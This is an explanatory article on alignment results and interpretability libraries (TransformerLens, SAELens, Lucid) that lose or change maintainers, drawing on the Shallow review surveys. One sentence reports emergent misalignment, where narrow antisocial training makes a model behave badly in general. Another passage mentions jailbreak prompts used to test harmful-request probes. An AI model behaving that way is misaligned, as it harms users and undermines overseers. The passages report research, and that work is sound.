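# Orphaned findings and unmaintained research code after small-team alignment results

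## What it means for a finding or a library to be orphaned

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Much of the field's staff works at large companies. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that more than 500 people work on the most common approach, nudging a trained model towards better outputs. But some of the field's most striking results, and several of its widely used software tools, came from groups of one to five people.

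Such a group often starts with one researcher's idea, or in a mentoring programme that pairs newcomers with an established researcher for a few months. Charitable funds pay for much of the work, often with grants that last months rather than years. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), the previous edition of the survey, lists Dovetail Research, a group working on the mathematics of agency, at two full-time people and $60,000 in publicly announced funding over 2023 and 2024. It lists Simplex, which applies a theory of prediction called computational mechanics to neural networks, at one to ten people and $74,000. A project on formalising the boundary between an agent and its surroundings had half a full-time person. The Center for AI Safety, a larger non-profit, had announced $9.8 million over the same two years. Many small projects have a bus factor of one, meaning that they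 would stall if one person left.

These groups publish quickly and informally. A result may first appear as a post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, two linked sites where much of the field discusses its work. It may or may not later appear as a preprint on arXiv, an open repository where researchers post papers without waiting for a journal. The code goes on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, where anyone can copy it, report a fault or propose a change. When the grant ends or the lead author takes another job, the post and code stay public, but there may be nobody responsible for maintaining them.

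An orphaned finding is a published result that nobody is extending, testing or explaining, even though it hasn't been refuted or absorbed into later work. Unmaintained code is software that is still public but has no maintainer to fix bugs, update dependencies, answer users' questions, review changes or release new versions.

### Interpretability, activations and sparse autoencoders

Much small-team work is in interpretability, the study of what a neural network computes internally. Developers build a language model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it predicts text well, rather than by writing its rules by hand. Nobody knows in advance what procedure those weights will carry out.

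The model turns each word or word fragment in a sentence into a long list of numbers, then updates that list layer by layer. These numbers are its activations. A researcher can record them, compare them across inputs, or overwrite some of them partway through and see how the output changes.

A single activation rarely means anything by itself, because the network uses the same activations for many unrelated concepts. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network, to separate these concepts. The SAE takes a list of activations x and computes a longer list of features, f = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU sets every negative value to zero. It then rebuilds the original list from the features as x̂ = Vf + c. In the simplest version, training minimises |x − x̂|² + λΣf, which is the reconstruction error plus a penalty, weighted by λ, on the total size of the features. The penalty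 pushes most features to zero on any one input, so the SAE has to rebuild the activations from a few of them. Researchers hope that each feature then has one meaning, such as a place or a programming language.

### Five fates of a result

In the simplest case, researchers extend their own published results, as Timaeus has done. The group studies how structure forms in a network during training. The 2024 survey lists it with ten or more people, $700,050 in announced funding and a series of papers that build on one another. A year later, Arb Research counted 14 outputs in the wider line of work.

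A finding can also avoid being orphaned because other people take it up. Emergent misalignment is the finding that training a model on one narrow antisocial task can make it behave badly in general. The finding was new in 2025, yet Arb Research counted 17 outputs on it in that year's edition. OpenAI was among those publishing on it.

Later work may instead refute a result, or show that it holds under fewer conditions than people had thought. Sometimes this work comes from people who had a stake in the method. In 2025 Lewis Smith and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for SAEs on practical tasks and said they were giving SAE research a lower priority. Research on SAEs continued, and the same year's survey lists 44 outputs on SAEs and related methods, more than on almost any other topic.

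An idea that has been absorbed under another name is harder to spot. *Appendices to the live agendas*, a companion to the survey's first edition in 2023, lists ideas that seemed dead and, for several, points to the work that absorbed them. One is iterated distillation and amplification, in which a person helped by copies of a model produces answers that are then used to train a better model. For this idea, the list points to work on critiques and recursive reward modelling. A reader who searched only for the old name would conclude that the idea had died.

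If none of these things has happened, the finding is an orphan. Only part of a result may be orphaned, as when other researchers take up the part with practical uses but don't pursue the puzzling part.

### What tells the fates apart

Later papers are the best evidence of whether a finding is orphaned, but someone has to read them to see how they use it. A paper that runs the method on a new model or tries to disprove the claim is much stronger evidence of continued work than one that mentions the result in its introduction.

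For software, GitHub shows the date of the last change, the release history, and users' reports with any replies. The replies are the best evidence of whether a tool is maintained, because a small, finished tool may need no changes for a year, but a long run of unanswered bug reports means that nobody is maintaining it. An owner can also archive a repository, which makes it read-only and publicly signals that work on it has stopped. Even then, the work may continue in a fork, a copy that somebody else develops.

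An author's own statement is the best evidence of why a project stopped, but such statements are scarce. In *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)*, boristhebrave (2025), an independent researcher on sabbatical, separated the projects that had produced useful output from those that had "failed fast", and pointed readers to a write-up of the second group because even negative results had some value. Without a statement like that, readers have to infer the reason for stopping. If the last change to a repository falls in the month when a grant ran out, money is a reasonable guess, but the author may equally have lost faith in the idea or found a better one.

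A low citation count is weak evidence that a finding or library has been orphaned. Scholarly indexes cover forum posts poorly, so a LessWrong post that shaped a dozen later posts may have almost no citations. When Arb Research looked for critiques of each line of work, it searched the links between LessWrong posts as well as Google Scholar. Engineers use libraries every day without citing them, and when a library is renamed, citations go to the new name. A high count is no better as evidence that a result is still being worked on, because a famous paper can collect hundreds of passing mentions while nobody tests its claim, and papers that refute a result also cite it.

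### Why code decays when nobody touches it

A typical interpretability library depends on PyTorch, which does the arithmetic, and Hugging Face's Transformers, which loads published models. Those rely on further packages and on drivers for the graphics chips that run the calculations. Each of these changes on its own schedule. If the developers of one package rename a function or drop an option, a library that depends on it can stop working even though nobody has edited the library. Changes that produce no error message are worse. If a new default setting slightly alters the results, a user who fails to reproduce a paper cannot tell whether the finding or the software is at fault.

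Authors can delay this by recording the exact version of every package they used. That suits code meant only to reproduce one paper. For a library it helps only for a while, because the frozen versions eventually fail on new chips and new releases of Python, and they cannot load models with newer architectures.

Supporting new models is probably the heavier burden. To record a model's activations, a library needs a description of where they arise, including what each layer is called, the order in which operations run, and how the model splits its attention among earlier words. Developers change these details from one model family to the next, so the library works only on older models until somebody writes an adapter. Without one, anyone who wanted to test a finding about a 2019 model on a current model would have to rebuild the tools first. Unmaintained code can therefore orphan a finding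 that people still think is interesting.

### The Shallow reviews and their Graveyards

The field's closest thing to a register of stopped work is a by-product of the annual surveys, which mainly list active work. The first survey, in 2023, said that the field had "nearly no ratchet", meaning almost no mechanism for keeping its gains, and that there was no common knowledge of what everyone was doing or had abandoned, and why. It also included a guess that more than ten of its own claims were inaccurate.

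That first edition had a section headed "Graveyard" in its appendices. It listed mostly ideas: ambitious value learning (with a question mark), market-making, logical inductors, and debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge. It gave little or no explanation of why work on any of them had stopped. For example, readers can't tell from the entry for logical inductors, a theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, whether researchers gave up on it or had simply finished the main proof.

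The 2024 edition has two lists. Under agendas without public outputs that year come Anthropic's externalised reasoning oversight, which meant getting a model to reason in readable language so that people could check the reasoning, and Tensor Programs at Elon Musk's company xAI. The Graveyard, for work "known to be inactive", includes:

- the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford;
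- the agent foundations programme of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with a note that some of its people continued elsewhere;
- "old-school OpenAI", meaning its AGI Readiness team, the name "Superalignment Team" and fourteen individuals, among them Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike;
- David Krueger's laboratory at Cambridge;
- the Alignment of Complex Systems Group's work on how language models interact.

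Most of these entries record the end of a name, and the research done under it often continued. Krueger's laboratory is also among the live entries of the same edition, at Mila, a research institute in Montreal. In the comments on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, a reader asked why only the Superalignment name was in the Graveyard, when the press had reported that OpenAI dissolved the whole team and its leaders left. One of the reviewers answered that the agenda was "alive in other parts of the community" even though the team had gone. The next edition supports both of them. It records no named successor to the team at OpenAI, but it lists four outputs on weak-to-strong generalisation, the use of weaker models to supervise stronger ones, which had been one of the team's main ideas.

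By 2025 the list of silent work had become a list of organisations: Conjecture, a London company, for its "cognitive software" agenda; Coordinal Research; and Workshop Labs. Arb Research added that they were "active otherwise". The Graveyard entries include half of FAIR, Meta's long-running AI laboratory, along with its JEPA models, and "Science of Evals", an effort to make the testing of AI models more rigorous, which is listed with a pointer to related work. Externalised reasoning oversight is on neither list, but the 2025 edition has a heading called chain of thought monitoring, with 17 outputs and a description close to the older idea. The surveys do not connect the two, so the link is an inference, but the older agenda seems to have been absorbed into the newer one and only looked silent a year earlier.

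The reviewers say they compiled these lists quickly. In 2024 they spent about an hour on each entry. They started from the previous year's list and moved down entries that had produced nothing public. To find new work, they collected every Alignment Forum post and read the top hundred by votes and novelty. In 2025 they spent about two hours on each entry and gathered more than 3,000 candidate links, which a language model sorted before people reviewed them by hand. For most of the agendas that seemed silent or inactive, they asked the researchers involved whether the review had missed anything. They then sent the draft to ten friends in the field and, after editing it, asked fifty researchers for a quick check.

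Mistakes still got through. The 2024 edition left out Steven Byrnes, who works mostly alone on how the brain produces social instincts and was still publishing; the reviewers restored his entry after he commented. In 2025 a commenter from AE Studio, a consultancy with its own alignment team, pointed out that the three papers under its heading had correct links but invented titles, and that the link for a critique went to a placeholder address. These errors appeared even though the reviewers had limited language models to one simple task at a time and had watched the results closely. *Methodology*, the page documenting the 2025 edition, rightly warns that the omission of a paper or researcher is "not strong negative evidence" about its relevance.

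For orphaned work, the surveys' design matters more than the slips. The surveys are organised by research agenda, meaning a line of work with a shared aim or method that usually spans several papers. A one-off finding has no entry of its own and goes into a general category, such as the 2025 heading for odd behaviours of language models. That category stays active as long as anyone publishes on any odd behaviour. The reviewers concentrate on papers and blog posts and leave out GitHub, so a library could lose its last maintainer without any change to the Graveyard.

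No one has measured how often small-team alignment results end up orphaned. A proper count would take every such result from a given year, follow each for two or three years and classify its outcome. The surveys can't replace this count because their categories change with every edition, and their coverage grew from about 200 links in 2023 to 300 and then 800, partly because the field grew and partly because the reviewers looked harder. Small projects do lose their headings between editions. In 2023 the live agendas included one researcher's work on predictions that influence what they predict, with $33,200 in funding, and a two-person attempt to define disempowerment mathematically, with $60,300. Neither has a heading among the live agendas of 2024. Someone would have to check each project individually to learn whether it finished, ran out of money or continued as part of something else.

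## TransformerLens and SAELens: two interpretability libraries and their changes of maintainer

The annual surveys leave out GitHub, so they don't measure how close a software library has come to losing its last maintainer. TransformerLens and SAELens, which interpretability researchers use heavily, are good test cases. TransformerLens has had four lead maintainers since 2022, and for part of that time outside contributors waited a long time for a reply. Joseph Bloom, who released SAELens, now works for the British government, and another of its authors has also moved on. Both libraries still had active developers in 2026. Each handover depended a good deal on who happened to know whom and on fairly small sums of money.

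### Reading and changing activations

TransformerLens is a Python library for studying a language model while it runs. A researcher loads a model, gives it a sentence, and gets back the logits (the model's scores for every possible next word fragment) and a stored copy of the activations (the intermediate values that led to those scores). Ordinary software for running models returns the prediction and discards the activations.

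The library does this with hooks, which are small functions that the researcher attaches to named points in the model. When the calculation reaches one of these points, the model passes its current activations to the hook and continues with whatever the hook returns. The researcher can write a hook that only records the activations and returns them unchanged, or one that returns zeros to switch off that part of the model and see which predictions get worse.

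Hooks also make it possible to copy activations from one run into another, a technique called activation patching. Suppose a researcher wants to know where a model retrieves the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The researcher runs "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and stores the activations, then runs the same sentence about the Colosseum but overwrites the activations at one layer and token position with the stored ones. If logit(Paris) − logit(Rome) rises sharply, the overwritten activations carried the information about the landmark. Repeating this for each layer and position shows where the information is. In a 12-layer model with a ten-token sentence, that takes 120 short runs.

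Such experiments are much easier to repeat when the points have the same names in every model. In older versions of TransformerLens, blocks.0.hook_resid_pre names the list of numbers entering the first layer, whether the model is OpenAI's GPT-2 or Meta's Llama. A researcher who has written a patching experiment for one can run it on the other by changing the model's name.

Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens in 2022. Nanda had worked on the interpretability team at Anthropic, which had an internal tool called Garcon for this kind of work. In the TransformerLens README, Nanda recalls leaving for independent research and getting "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling". Nanda wanted the library to let people outside large companies do the same experiments, often on a small model in a free online notebook. It later became the basis of the interpretability lessons in ARENA, a course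 for people entering alignment research.

### One implementation for every model

The common names made new models harder to support. Hugging Face distributes each model with code that runs it, and the code differs between model families. Up to version 2, TransformerLens instead used its own transformer, HookedTransformer, which had the hooks built in. To support a new model, somebody had to write a conversion that copied the published weights into HookedTransformer, and extend HookedTransformer to handle anything the new model did differently.

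Models differ in many small ways. GPT-2 normalises its activations before each step by subtracting their mean μ and dividing by their spread σ, and it then applies learned scales γ and offsets β:

y = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β

where ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry. Llama models skip the mean and the offset. Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, sends each word fragment through two of eight alternative sub-networks in every layer. Each difference became another option inside HookedTransformer, and each option could interact badly with the others.

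HookedTransformer also rewrote the weights as it loaded them, to make them easier to study. If the step after normalisation computes Wy + b, the library could fold γ and β into it by replacing W with W·diag(γ) and b with b + Wβ. The model's output stays the same, but a researcher reading W no longer has to account for γ separately. This simplification is useful, but it gave contributors another step where they could make a mistake when adding a model.

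Conversion mistakes are hard to notice because a model converted with a slightly wrong constant may still produce fluent text while its activations are off by a few per cent. A researcher would then be studying a different model from the one released. Comparing the converted model's logits with those from Hugging Face's version can reveal the error. The project's automatic tests did this kind of check for the smaller models in each family, but even the smallest Llama had seven billion weights, too many for routine testing.

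Upkeep grew with each new model family, because each one needed its own conversion and a change to the shared code could break support for any existing family. The maintainer had no control over how many new families companies released.

### The backlog in April 2024

By early 2024 Bloom was maintaining TransformerLens. He had previously used the library in his independent research on decision transformers, which are models trained to choose actions. *April 2023*, a report on the Long-Term Future Fund's grants, records $50,000 for this research (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). At the end of March 2024 he asked Bryce Meyer, a software engineer with almost 15 years of experience, to become primary maintainer. Meyer started part time at the beginning of April.

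In *TransformerLens 2.0*, Meyer described the first month. Many pull requests (changes that outsiders propose to a project's code) "had been awaiting reply for quite some time". Meyer and the contributors dealt with all of them and merged about 30 from around 20 people, including support for Mixtral and Llama 3. The list of reported problems was still full.

The project was not quite unmaintained, since it had kept releasing versions, up to at least 1.17. About twenty people had already done much of the missing work, but their code needed someone with the authority and time to review and approve it. A project like this can look active from outside because many people are proposing changes, while its users keep running into bugs that someone has already fixed.

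Meyer also found that updates had been breaking users' code without warning. Under semantic versioning, a common convention, a version's first number changes when an update removes or renames something that users' programs may rely on, so moving from 1.3 to 1.9 should be safe. TransformerLens had not followed the convention strictly. Somewhere between 1.0 and 1.17, developers had renamed some of the keys that users look up. Meyer discovered a handful of these changes while updating old demonstrations, but decided that finding them all was probably not worth the time. Instead, he declared a new major version, 2.0, and promised that code written for it would keep working through every 2.x release.

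This means that a reader needs the exact version number to rerun a paper's experiment. If the paper used version 1.4, for example, nobody has a full list of what changed afterwards. The documentation also described the newest code on GitHub, so users of the latest release sometimes read about functions they did not yet have. Meyer put unfinished work on a separate branch, a parallel copy of the code, so that the published manual would match the published software.

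Meyer also made less visible repairs. He split up a file that had grown to nearly 3,000 lines and 18 classes, without changing how anyone used it. He separated tests of single pieces from tests that depended on outside resources, so that developers could find the cause of a failure sooner. Work like this doesn't produce papers, so a researcher maintaining a library between projects has little reason to do it.

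Keeping up with the growing number of models was the problem Meyer could not solve quickly. Missing models were among the most common complaints in conversations with around a dozen people. He listed three possible solutions: a general wrapper around Hugging Face's own code, plugins that let outsiders add models, or a tidier way of configuring the existing design. He thought it "very likely" that none of them would be the solution.

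### TransformerBridge and the handover to Larson

The first idea largely turned out to be the solution, though it took two years. Jonah Larson, a software engineer who became primary maintainer in February 2026, announced the result on 17 April. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) called the old approach "a beautiful design in theory" and said that adding models had been the biggest single difficulty of versions 1 and 2. Model support had lagged behind the field, and requests for particular models had kept piling up. Meyer had cleared the queue of contributions in a month, but more effort on the same design could not have kept up for long.

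The new system, TransformerBridge, wraps the Hugging Face model without changing it. For each architecture, contributors write a file called an architecture adapter, which identifies the attention step, the normalisation and other parts of the model. The bridge uses this file to attach hooks at the matching places under common names. Hugging Face's code still does the arithmetic, which removes a class of copying errors.

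Version 2.0 supported roughly two dozen model families. Version 3.0 launched with support for 48 architectures and about 9,000 models. The number of architectures is a better measure of the developers' work, because a great many published models are variants of the same few architectures, and each adapter covers nearly 190 models on average. A table in the documentation shows which models someone has checked from end to end.

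Upkeep still grows with each new architecture, but more slowly. Adapters also introduce a new risk, because they depend on how Hugging Face names and arranges the parts of a model and could break if Hugging Face reorganises them. The project's tests compare each adapter's output with the original model's, which ought to catch most such failures.

The same suite may make it possible to automate some of the work. Larson was building a tool in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, drafts an adapter from the architecture's Hugging Face identifier. A contributor would then finish it, though Larson hoped eventually to automate the whole job. This is a sensible place to try automation because a maintainer can check whether the draft reproduces the original model's numbers and need not trust the tool, although someone still has to confirm that each hook sits where its name suggests.

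The bridge no longer folds and centres the weights by default, so its activations match Hugging Face's and differ from HookedTransformer's. Anyone who moves an old experiment to the bridge and wants the same numbers needs to turn on a compatibility mode first. The TransformerLens migration guide shows the old and new code side by side. Code that calls HookedTransformer will run throughout 3.x, but Larson intends to remove HookedTransformer in the next major version, and any project that hasn't moved by then will have to stay on an old release. Some functions were also missing when 3.0 came out, including the old option for splitting a large model across several GPUs.

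Larson and Meyer had worked together on several complex projects at an earlier job. Larson had followed the design of 3.0 since the summer of 2025 and contributed code from that autumn, so the two overlapped for some months before the change of maintainer, and Meyer kept answering questions afterwards. By contrast, Meyer had started within days of Bloom asking in 2024. Larson wrote that Meyer needed "to take a step back" but did not say why, and the reason can't be inferred from the dates.

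A June 2026 copy of the README is inconsistent about who maintains the library. Its first lines list Meyer and Larson as maintainers, the credits list only Meyer, and the suggested citation lists Nanda and Bloom. All four have held the role, but a funder or user who relied on the citation would write to two people who had handed it over years before.

### What a year of upkeep costs

In April 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that has paid for a lot of independent alignment research, gave Meyer a one-year stipend of $90,000. That matches the 2.0 announcement, where he said he hoped to work on the library full time for at least the next year.

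In 2025 Meyer asked for $30,000 through Manifund, a charity whose website lets donors pick projects to support. Of this, $10,000 would pay Meyer for two months of work on TransformerBridge, at $5,000 a month instead of the earlier $7,500, and $3,000 would go to Fabian, a mentee who had been contributing for a year. The full amount would let Meyer manage TransformerLens for the rest of 2025. Nanda, who had suggested that Meyer apply, paid for the two months. He declared a conflict of interest because he had created the library and had projects that would benefit from the work.

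Meyer already had a working prototype and expected to reach a beta within the two months. The beta came out, and he later reported that it covered 90% of what people did with version 2 and that he had funding to work full-time until the end of the year. The finished version followed in April 2026 under Larson. Covering the remaining uses took much longer than the two months funded by the first $10,000, as often happens with software that many people already depend on.

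One supporter, Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali, pointed out on the Manifund page that more than 500 public GitHub repositories relied on TransformerLens. Some belonged to organisations including Meta and the AI safety groups Redwood Research, METR and Apollo Research. The $90,000 stipend works out to less than $180 per repository for the year.

That figure is rough. Many of the 500 are probably finished coursework or abandoned experiments that no longer need support. The count also leaves out private code, and a company's private project may depend on the library just as heavily. It dates from about a year after the stipend began.

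Still, the figure of $180 per repository gives a rough idea of how much time maintenance has to save to be worth funding. An engineer paid $90,000 for 250 working days a year costs $360 a day, so $180 buys half a day. Meyer's work therefore justified the stipend if it saved the people behind each repository half a day over the year. If only 50 of the 500 repositories were in real use, it would have to save the people behind each of those five days. Someone who needed a new model and had to write and check the conversion alone could easily lose that much time.

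But none of these users pays. Each gains if somebody else pays, and no single project gains enough to hire a maintainer, so the money has to come from a donor who cares about the whole field. In 2025 that depended on a few people commenting on a web page. Larson's announcement doesn't mention any funding. EA Funds, which ran the Long-Term Future Fund, has announced that it is closing the fund and replacing it with the Transformative AI Fund, for work on AI safety and governance.

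### SAELens, Neuronpedia and Decode Research

SAELens is a library for training and analysing sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It began as a companion to TransformerLens, which supplied the activations. In April 2024 contributors added a class to TransformerLens for inserting an SAE into a running model. Meyer removed the class just before version 2.0 and directed its users to SAELens.

Bloom released the first packaged version of SAELens on 6 April 2024, according to the release dates on piwheels' *sae-lens* page, about a week after he had approached Meyer about TransformerLens. By then he was also directing the development of a website and doing research with Nanda in MATS, a mentoring programme. No source gives his reasons for handing over TransformerLens, but he can't have had much time left for it.

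The website was Neuronpedia, which Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, had started in the summer of 2023 as a reference work on the individual neurons of GPT-2. For a while it was a game in which players explained what made a neuron fire, a language model scored their explanations, and a leaderboard ranked the best players. Lin (2025) recalled in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that the game gathered more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. But it served one narrow research question. In early 2024, at Bloom's urging, Lin closed the game and rebuilt the site as a place where researchers could publish SAEs, search their features and test them on new sentences.

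Both projects grew out of small grants. Manifund gives some individuals, called regrantors, a budget to award at their discretion, and in July 2023 two of them gave $25,000 to Bloom and $2,500 to Neuronpedia. In a 2026 appeal for donations, Manifund counted these among its best early grants and credited Bloom's with the release of SAELens. Such an appeal naturally features successes, and SAELens was first released nine months after the grant, which covered only six months of research. The money seems to have let Bloom keep working independently until he found something that others needed. His earlier grant from the Long-Term Future Fund had not been for a library either. The fund's evaluator had encouraged him to apply for jobs at safety organisations, thinking that most people get more done there than alone.

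Neuronpedia then received a year's funding from the Long-Term Future Fund, and later money from several other donors, including OpenAI's Superalignment team. The site and the library now both belong to Decode Research. Decode's donation page lists Ashgro Inc. as its fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and administers money for a project that is not itself a charity. The only donor shown on the page is David Chanin, who develops SAELens.

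Chanin's role grew as others left. Bloom went to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, where he leads work on model transparency. Curt Tigges, a SAELens author who worked at Decode, also left. Nanda then asked Chanin to apply for a regrant and funded his $6,800 application in full. In a comment on the Manifund page, Nanda explained that Tigges had been the main person at Decode with a research background, and that Chanin could bring research expertise to complement Lin's engineering.

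Chanin had been reviewing and writing SAELens code for some time before he took over. In July 2024, when Bloom was still active, the library's package page listed both of them as maintainers, so at least two people could maintain it before anybody left. For a small library, that probably matters more than the size of the grant. The new maintainer of TransformerLens in 2024, by contrast, had to learn the code and the community while clearing a backlog.

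The repository took longer to transfer. The SAELens release notes show developers correcting links to a new address in October 2025, and the project is now hosted under an account in Decode's name. In June 2026 the TransformerLens README still linked to SAELens under Bloom's personal GitHub account. Only the owner of a personal account can hand over full control of its repositories, so an absent owner can delay a project even when its developers are ready to continue.

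In July 2025 the developers released version 6 of SAELens, a substantial rewrite. By then researchers had invented several kinds of SAE besides the simplest. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest features on each input and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature and keeps the feature's value only if it exceeds that threshold. In version 6 each kind has its own configuration class, as the SAELens page *Training Sparse Autoencoders* explains, so a developer can change one kind with less risk to the others. The developers of both libraries put whatever changes fastest, models in TransformerLens and types of SAE in SAELens, into separate pieces that a contributor can write without understanding everything else.

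They also made SAELens less dependent on TransformerLens, the older library. According to the version 6 documentation, SAELens's SAEs work with activations from any source, including Hugging Face's software and nnsight, an alternative to TransformerLens. SAELens users who wanted to study a recent model no longer had to wait for TransformerLens 3.0, which was still nine months away.

The rewrite changed how training code is laid out, so users had to do some work to adopt it. The developers wrote a migration guide and published five trial versions over eleven weeks before the final release, while still fixing version 5. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that by January 2026 Chanin was actively developing the library and had added further types of SAE. SourcePulse's *SAELens by decoderesearch*, a page of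 automatically collected statistics, shows 22 pull requests in a 30-day period around February 2026. It also lists Tigges and Bloom among the maintainers, but the names are in the same order as in the library's suggested citation, so the page most likely lists the people named in the citation as maintainers.

Neuronpedia became open source on 31 March 2025, after Lin and colleagues had stopped most new development for two months to clean up and document the code. The release included more than four terabytes of data and a way for anyone to run a copy of the site. Lin's main reason was that each collaboration with researchers needed Decode's engineers, and there were too few of them. The release also means that somebody else could keep the site going if Decode closed. That might not be easy, since Lin named poor documentation and structure as the biggest risk of the release, and a public service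 costs money to run, unlike a library on GitHub.

Nanda wrote the first library, mentored Bloom, prompted Meyer's application and recruited Chanin. Larson came through Meyer instead. These were good choices as far as anyone can tell from the results. But if another library had been in the same position in April 2024, and none of its users had Nanda's contacts, there might have been nobody to ask.

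### After Google DeepMind lowered the priority of SAEs

Unlike a more general tool such as TransformerLens, a tool for a particular method is at risk if researchers lose interest in that method. That looked possible for SAELens and Neuronpedia in March 2025, when Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its negative results on SAEs.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to detect prompts in which a user asks a model for something harmful. The usual tool is a linear probe. Given a list of activations x, it computes a score w·x + b, where w and b are learned from labelled examples, and a high score marks the prompt as harmful. The researchers compared this with probes that each used only a few SAE features instead of raw activations. They expected these probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because with so few inputs they would be less likely to fit accidental patterns in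 the training data.

They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other datasets, which included jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) that were absent from the training data. The ordinary linear probe was almost perfect even on these. A probe with a single SAE feature could not fit even the training examples. With about 20 features it fitted them well but did clearly worse on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse than one on the originals, which suggests that the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information.

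The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs because the team had used them to find accidental cues in the data, such as prompts from one source ending in brackets, and had removed these cues before training the linear probe. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods without SAEs could spot such cues about as well. Smith and colleagues concluded that the field had probably over-invested in SAEs. The lower priority applied to fundamental SAE research, though, and the team expected SAEs to remain useful for exploring puzzling behaviour.

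Work on SAELens didn't slow down. Its developers issued 12 releases in the first three months of 2025 and 20 between 4 April and 18 July, not counting trial versions of version 6, a rewrite of the library. Release counts measure developers' activity rather than users' demand, and some releases fix a single bug. But the first trial of version 6 appeared a month after DeepMind's post, which suggests that the developers didn't plan to abandon the library. Neuronpedia's code became open source within days of the post, but not in reaction to it, since Lin had made that decision two months earlier.

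DeepMind also kept making SAEs. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), released in December, is a collection of SAEs and related tools for every size of Gemma 3 model, from 270 million to 27 billion weights. The interpretability team trained more than a trillion parameters for it and believed it to be the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI laboratory. The team used a newer training method that corrects some known flaws, and Neuronpedia hosted the public demonstration. The release is consistent with the 2025 post, since a team can stop studying how to improve a tool and still supply it to people who want to use it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) show that its researchers were still developing new SAE variants in the summer of 2026.

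Critics of a method also need good software, because a negative result is weak evidence if the SAEs behind it were badly trained. Chanin, for example, has worked on feature absorption, one of the flaws that DeepMind's team listed. When Neuronpedia turned to SAEs in 2024, its founders considered the possibility that the method would prove disappointing. They wrote in their announcement that Neuronpedia would help researchers find that out as soon as possible, and that they expected to discard some of its functions along the way.

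Since then Neuronpedia has broadened its range of methods. Its blog, *The Residual Stream*, lists eight posts for 2026 up to 9 November, compared with five for 2025, the first of them dated 31 March. The headlines for May and June 2026 include new SAEs, a tool for browsing attention heads, and natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text. The headlines after June are all about methods other than SAEs.

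Lin also stopped relying on other people's software to run the site. By January 2026 Neuronpedia used nnsight for several of its larger models. In August, *Introducing* (Lin, 2026) presented interp-engine, which Lin and colleagues had built from scratch, with help from AI, to do all of the site's production work. It offers 34 standard hook points across model architectures, so it overlaps heavily with TransformerLens, and for one large model it processes over 40 times as much text per second as Hugging Face's software. The team checked it against other interpretability tools on more than 50 models, and found and helped fix errors in some of those tools. Researchers now have another library to choose from, and its maintainers have a reason to keep it working that TransformerLens's maintainers never had, because their own website goes down if it breaks.

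In the November post, Neuronpedia returned to individual neurons, which Lin had started with. It added 8.6 million of them from nine models, along with 1.3 million explanations from the community.

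## Lucid and other research code left as it was when its authors moved on

TransformerLens and SAELens found new maintainers when their old ones left, but Lucid, an older interpretability library, did not. Chris Olah's small group at OpenAI relied on it for the Circuits articles of 2020 and 2021, in which they tried to work out, neuron by neuron, how a network recognises images. Lucid's developers last released a version in March 2021, and later that year Olah was publishing work on language models at Anthropic.

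### Drawing what a neuron responds to

Lucid produces pictures by a method called feature visualisation. A neuron in an image network is a function that takes an image and returns one number, its activation. A researcher could search a collection of photographs for the ones that give the highest activation, but photographs are ambiguous. If the top ones all show dogs on grass, the neuron might respond to either. Feature visualisation builds an image from nothing instead:

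1. Start with an image x made of random noise.
2. Run the network on x and record a(x), the activation of the chosen neuron.
3. Compute the gradient ∇a(x), which gives, for every pixel, how fast the activation would rise if that pixel got slightly brighter.
4. Change all the pixels a little in that direction: x ← x + η∇a(x), where η is a small step size.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a few hundred times.

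This procedure adjusts the image while the network's weights stay fixed, the reverse of training. InceptionV1, the network in the Circuits articles, applies each neuron to every patch of the image, so one neuron has many activations. A common choice, which *Illuminated Decision Trees with Lucid* (2019) describes for a classifier of blood cells, is to raise the average activation over all positions. Without further restrictions, the procedure often produces static that activates the neuron but that people can't interpret. Lucid therefore shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive small changes build up.

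The finished picture is a clue about the neuron and needs checking. The experiments in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) used 512 steps by default, but for one figure the researchers picked the number that gave the best-looking picture, since there is no principled rule for when to stop. They also pointed out that the pictures look very unlike natural images, so a network can treat the two differently. They hid a photograph in a layer's weights to show that a visualisation need not reflect what a neuron does on ordinary inputs.

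Olah's group did check, at least for the neurons they cared about most. Some InceptionV1 neurons respond to curves at particular angles. In *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems, Nanda (2023) recalls that the group traced the roughly 50,000 weights that produce these neurons, understood them well enough to write replacements by hand, and put these into the network. This recovered most of the original performance, and few claims about the inside of a neural network have passed such a demanding test.

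### From a Google release to an archived repository

Google Research's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* announced Lucid in early 2018 as an extension of the company's work on DeepDream, a program known for its hallucinatory pictures. Lucid came with notebooks that ran in Colab, Google's free online programming service, so readers could reproduce an article's images by pressing a button. Olah then moved to OpenAI, where the group used Lucid and helped maintain it, but the repository stayed under the account of TensorFlow, Google's software for neural networks.

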